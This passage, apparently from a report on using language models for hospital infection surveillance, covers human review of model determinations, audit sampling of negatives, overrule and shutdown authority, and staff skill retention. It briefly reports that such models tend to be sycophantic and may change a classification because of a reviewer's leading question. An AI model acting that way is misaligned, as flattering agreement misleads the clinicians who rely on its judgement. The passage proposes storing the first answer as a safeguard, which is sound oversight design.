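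A bolder option is for people to review only exceptions and audit samples once a model has matched human reviewers. Guillermo Rodriguez Nava, who told Mason that preventionists would eventually need to read only the model's positives, comes closest to advocating this. But Rodriguez Nava still considers double-checking necessary and wants validation in more varied hospitals. Nobody in the surveillance literature appears to defend ending human review of a language model's positives as well, though Alzyood and colleagues leave open whether a different model could work alone. A reasonable argument for ending that review is that reviewers of a very accurate model may introduce more errors than they correct, but this depends on an error rate that no one has yet demonstrated on real charts.

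None of these proposals sets out how people would find the infections a model misses. At Barnes-Jewish, the system's negative results were about as likely to be wrong as its positive ones, so reviewers should spend some of their time checking the negatives.

### Which cases go to a person

When a hospital decides how far to rely on a model for each type of infection, the number of charts and the consequences of an error matter at least as much as the model's accuracy. Across all three prompts, GPT-5.1 was right on 97.2% of answers about surgical site infections, 92.9% for CAUTI, 89.7% for ventilator-associated pneumonia, 81.0% for *C. difficile* and 80.4% for CLABSI. But the test had only 12 to 17 invented cases for each type, and accuracy can differ on real notes. Stanford's surgical tool raised 1,576 false alarms about surgical site infections, the type GPT-5.1 classified best.

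| Infection | What people should read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CLABSI | Every candidate | Few candidates at most hospitals, and difficult exclusions |
| CAUTI | Every candidate, unless CDC accepts a language model as a screening tool | Symptoms are often missing from the records a model receives |
| Surgical site infection | Positives, exceptions and a sample of negatives | Thousands of operations, and hospitals already read only charts that software selects |
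| Infections tracked only for internal use | Exceptions and a sample | No published ratio or payment depends on the count |

The exceptions should not depend on the model's own confidence. In one of the invented cases, a chest X-ray report described no definite new consolidation, the shadowing that suggests pneumonia. GPT-5.1 recognised that the finding was equivocal and still answered pneumonia under two of the three prompts. Software can identify many risky cases without asking the model how sure it is. A person should decide a case if any of these conditions applies:

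- The model used an exclusion to rule the case out, for example by attributing a bloodstream infection to another site.
- A date falls within a day of a cut-off, or a catheter came out on the day a symptom appeared.
- The patient came from another hospital, or an expected document is missing.
- Two runs of the model disagree, or the model disagrees with coded rules.
- The deciding passage is hedged, as in "probably muscular".
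- Someone on the ward or in the laboratory disputes the determination.

The condition on catheter removal would have sent six of the 21 confirmed misses at Barnes-Jewish to a person for review, but every condition also adds work. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 candidates, the model called 305 positive and missed 30 infections among the 695 negatives. If the conditions selected 150 of those negatives, including half of the misses, people would read 455 charts and the hospital would report 285 infections instead of 270. A hospital should test its list of conditions on last year's cases before adopting it, because conditions that covered most of the negatives would save almost no work.

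### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer needs the evidence for each element of the definition, with its date, source and exact words. For a possible CAUTI, this means when staff inserted and removed the catheter, the culture result, the highest temperature in the window and any sentence about symptoms. The screen should also show the strongest passage against the model's answer and list the documents the model did not receive, such as the nursing notes for 8 March, so that the reviewer can check them.

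Hospital software can already link statements to their sources. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes a tool that staff use at Sentara Health, a system of 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, to plan patients' care after discharge. Clicking on a citation opens the original entry in the chart. The tool also searches records from outside the health system, which is where the culture result that GPT-4o lacked in the VA study would have been. Case managers tried the early version and asked for a summary of the previous 24 hours, which Sentara now describes as the most-used feature. Preventionists would probably have similar requests, such as a list of everything that changed since a case first appeared. (TechTarget's account relies on the vendor and its customer, neither of which is a neutral judge of the tool.)

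It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the model's answer before or after judging the case. Seeing it first saves time but increases the risk of automation bias. No published trial appears to have compared the two orders in infection surveillance. The Oregon audit, in which reviewers formed a view before learning the hospital's view, supports judging first. A sensible compromise would be to hide the answer at first for the exceptions and audited negatives, and show it for the rest. Hiding it doesn't make the reviewer fully independent, since someone who sees three quotations about redness at a line site can guess what the model concluded. The reviewer should therefore be able to search the whole chart from the same screen.

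Conversation with the model is also risky because, as Basnet and colleagues warn, these systems tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user too readily. If a preventionist asks "Isn't this pain just muscular?", the model may change its answer because of the wording. The system should store the model's first answer before any conversation begins, and staff should record any later change as the reviewer's decision.

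The time reviewers need also varies from case to case. In the VA study of CLABSI by Morgan and colleagues, a quarter of the reviews done with the model's help took more than 25 minutes, and another quarter took six minutes or less. A hospital that scheduled the median of 14 minutes for every case would rush the difficult ones.

### Who may overrule the model, and who may stop it

Any preventionist should be able to overrule the model, whether to add a case or remove one. Because hospitals gain from low infection counts, removing a case should also require a second preventionist's agreement. In the hospital with 1,000 candidates, the second preventionist would review about 35 false positives a year, which would take around eight hours at 14 minutes each.

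If the two preventionists disagree, a small panel can decide, as two physicians did in the VA study. The panel must apply the written criteria rather than its own clinical opinion. Questions about what the definition means should go to CDC.

For each overruled case, the hospital should store the model's version and answer, the passages it quoted, the reviewer's answer, the criterion on which the two answers differed, and the names of those who approved the change. An entry such as "clinically not a line infection" would stand out because it lacks a criterion. The hospital should also have someone reread a sample of the overruled cases. Suppose 35 of the 305 positives were false, and reviewers removed those along with 15 real infections. The hospital would report 255 infections instead of 270, and nobody could detect the error from the totals.

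The head of infection prevention should be able to stop the system alone and on the same day, without permission from the vendor or from an executive whose budget depends on the infection count. IT staff need the same power when a data feed fails. Before the system starts, the hospital should write down the reasons for stopping it, including missing data, an unannounced change of model, a sudden jump or fall in the count, and poor audit results. Restarting should require more people than stopping, including someone who has checked that the fault is gone.

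When the hospital stops the model, preventionists take over the unread charts and reread any determinations the model has made since the fault began. In the example, a month without the model would add about 58 negatives to their usual workload, or 24 hours of reading at 25 minutes each. The hospital can stop the model only if it still has people with the time and skill to do this reading.

### Auditing the negatives

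Suppose an auditor in the example reads 35 of the 695 negatives, chosen at random. With 30 missed infections among the 695, the auditor will find about 1.5 on average. The chance of finding none is roughly

$$\left(\frac{665}{695}\right)^{35} \approx 0.21$$

So about one audit in five would come back clean although the model had missed a tenth of all infections. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs about 68 charts, because $(665/695)^{68} \approx 0.05$. (The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same chart twice. Without repeats, 65 charts are enough.)

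If reviewers find no missed infections in 35 charts, the model could still have missed as many as 55 overall, at one-sided 95% confidence. Its sensitivity would then be 83%.

Finding a single miss isn't very informative either, since a hospital whose model has 90% sensitivity already knows it misses some infections. The hospital mostly needs to know whether misses have become more common. It could decide in advance to return to full review if an audit of 68 negatives found six or more infections. With 30 misses in total, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one audit in 15. If misses doubled to 60, it would detect the change only slightly more than half the time, so the hospital would also need to combine results from several audits.

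At 25 minutes a chart, auditing 68 charts takes about 28 hours, and reading all 695 would take about 290. The audit therefore uses about a tenth of the time saved by not reading the negatives.

Auditors also need the full chart. At Barnes-Jewish, a random sample of about 80 of the 616 negatives would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 21 missed infections. Auditors who read only the records the system received could recognise at most six of the 21, and would have to sample about 240 negatives for the same chance of finding one.

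The 616 negatives also accumulated over three and a half years. One year would produce about 176 negative charts, including six misses, and an auditor would have to read about 69 of them, or two in five. The number of charts an audit requires barely falls as a hospital gets smaller.

Auditors can find more errors if they choose charts where a miss is likely, such as those of patients who received antibiotics for a urinary infection that the model had ruled out. If 139 such charts contained 20 of the 30 misses, auditors who read 35 of them would find about five. They can't use a sample chosen this way to estimate how common misses are among all the negatives, so the hospital still needs a random sample.

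The hospital then has to add any infection the auditor finds to its official count. This is slightly unfair, because a hospital that audits 68 negatives would report about 273 infections, while an identical one that audits none would report 270. If a poor audit result led the first hospital to reread everything, it would report 300. Publishing the number of negatives read alongside the count would let outsiders distinguish worse care from a more thorough search.

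### Why some auditors should come from outside

Every missed infection an internal auditor finds makes the auditor's own hospital look worse, so staff have a reason not to search too hard, even if none would deliberately hide a case. Colleagues may also make the same mistake, as the three reviewers at UNC did. People who have worked around a gap in the records for years may no longer notice it.

Internal audits are still useful because local staff know where to find things and can check a few charts every month. Outsiders could repeat the check once a year. Hospitals could do this cheaply by auditing one another, under agreements that protect patients' data. Auditing 68 charts would take each hospital about 28 hours. Two hospitals that always paired up might be lenient with each other, so a state health department or hospital network should assign the pairs and change them each year. The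 audited hospital needs a right of reply because outside auditors also make mistakes, as they did in Oregon.

Doctors could do some of this work. *Infectious diseases specialists as clinical auditors* argues that these specialists are well suited to auditing, partly because they already oversee reporting to NHSN. The audits it describes mostly concern antibiotics, such as whether a patient got the right drug in time, where clinical judgement helps. In a surveillance audit, they would have to apply the definition even when they thought the result was clinically wrong, so they would need training first.

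### Keeping the skill to disagree

People who rarely read whole charts may lose the ability to tell when a model is wrong. In the annual test described earlier, preventionists who spent at least nine hours a week on surveillance passed far more often than the rest, though stronger readers may be given more of the work. If practice does matter, automation could weaken this skill at Barnes-Jewish, where the whole team spends up to 60 hours a week on HAI surveillance, according to Nordman and colleagues. Cutting that by two-thirds would leave at most 20 hours, enough for only two people to spend nine hours each.

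A hospital could assign all the reading to those two people, who would then be hard to replace, or have everyone take turns reviewing charts without the model. The audit of negatives provides good practice because the auditor reads a complete chart without seeing the model's answer. Mixing in some positives would keep the auditor from assuming that the answer is always no.

Staff turnover makes this more urgent. APIC's *Public Policy* cites a 2020 survey showing that 40% of the infection prevention workforce would reach retirement age within ten years. It adds that a quarter of hospitals had at least one preventionist vacancy even before the pandemic. Many who learned the definitions by reading charts will therefore leave just as their successors start learning from a model's drafts. New preventionists should classify their first months of cases by hand.

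Training in AI is also becoming part of the job. Infection Control Today's *AI in Infection Prevention* (2026) calls AI literacy an increasingly important skill for preventionists, and APIC's *AI Top 10 Launch* introduces a toolkit on terminology, uses and barriers. General courses are a start, but the doctors in the ChatGPT experiment had taken one and still followed wrong advice. Preventionists would learn more from reviewing charts that their own hospital's model got wrong, mixed with ones it got right.

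Somebody also has to monitor data feeds and model versions, which few preventionists are trained to do. The *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper* predicts that data scientists will become increasingly important to infection prevention programmes as they adopt AI. Nordman and colleagues warn that maintaining such a system could use up some of the time it saves.

### What small hospitals can afford

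Many small hospitals could not staff this scheme. *More Time for Prevention* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a survey of 43 preventionists, about half of them at critical access hospitals, a US category for small and mostly rural hospitals. About a third of the respondents' hospitals had less than one full-time preventionist, and fewer than half had support from a physician in infectious diseases or epidemiology. A second preventionist or a panel of physicians would have to come from elsewhere. Some of these hospitals received laboratory results on paper or by telephone, so they would need digital records before they could use a model.

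For CLABSI, the safe option that takes the least work at such a hospital is to keep reviewing every candidate. Even an average US hospital probably has fewer than 20 candidates a year, and reading them all would take about eight hours. The audit alone would require reading more charts than the hospital has candidates.

Sharing makes more sense for infections with many charts to review, such as surgical ones. If ten small hospitals used the same model and the same rules, they could divide a 68-chart audit among themselves, and each hospital would review about seven charts in about three hours. They could also share a panel for disputes and one person to look after the software. Each hospital would still have to check that its own data were reaching the model.

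### Why people should still study the cases

Basnet and colleagues would keep human review even if counting were automatic, because a correct count rarely shows why the infections happened. Suppose a ward has four CLABSIs in three months. Someone who reads the charts may notice that in three of the cases the line stayed in for days after it was last used. The CLABSI definition does not include whether the patient still needed the line, so a system could classify all four cases correctly without revealing this pattern.

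Models can suggest explanations, but reviewers in the VA study by AlShanqeeti and colleagues mostly disagreed with GPT-4o about whether an infection was preventable. Sundermann and colleagues had more success with an algorithm that looked for shared exposures in outbreaks, though someone still had to confirm the routes it proposed. Some causes never appear in the record, and a preventionist will learn of them only by asking. A nurse may know, for example, that the usual dressing kits ran out over a weekend.

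Some infections that don't count towards the CLABSI total are still worth studying. If the laboratory had identified the bacteria from the leukaemia patient's wound more precisely, his infection would not have counted, although the care of his line would have been the same. Preventionists now come across such cases while ruling them out. If a model closes the negative cases, preventionists will no longer learn from them in this way, so the hospital should choose some excluded cases for discussion.

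Several of these projects aim mainly to free time for prevention. Abby Sung, who led the Barnes-Jewish study, says in WashU Medicine's *Researchers augment infection surveillance tool with AI* that the aim was to give preventionists more time for education and walkthroughs. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, proposes automating CAUTI and CLABSI surveillance because interpreting the definitions leaves its team less time to prevent infections.

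There is only slight evidence that time saved on chart review goes to other infection prevention work. In a second survey that Martonicz describes, 16 of 34 preventionists at small hospitals answered questions about their work after their hospitals adopted electronic surveillance. More than 80% said they had more time to examine infections in depth, and two-thirds said they had more time for ward rounds. The software was not a language model, the answers were self-reported, and Karen Jones, who presented the results, works for Wolters Kluwer, a surveillance software vendor. A hospital short of money could instead cut the preventionists' hours. Before the system goes live, a hospital that expects to save four hours a week on CAUTI charts, as Barnes-Jewish might, could schedule ward visits for those hours.
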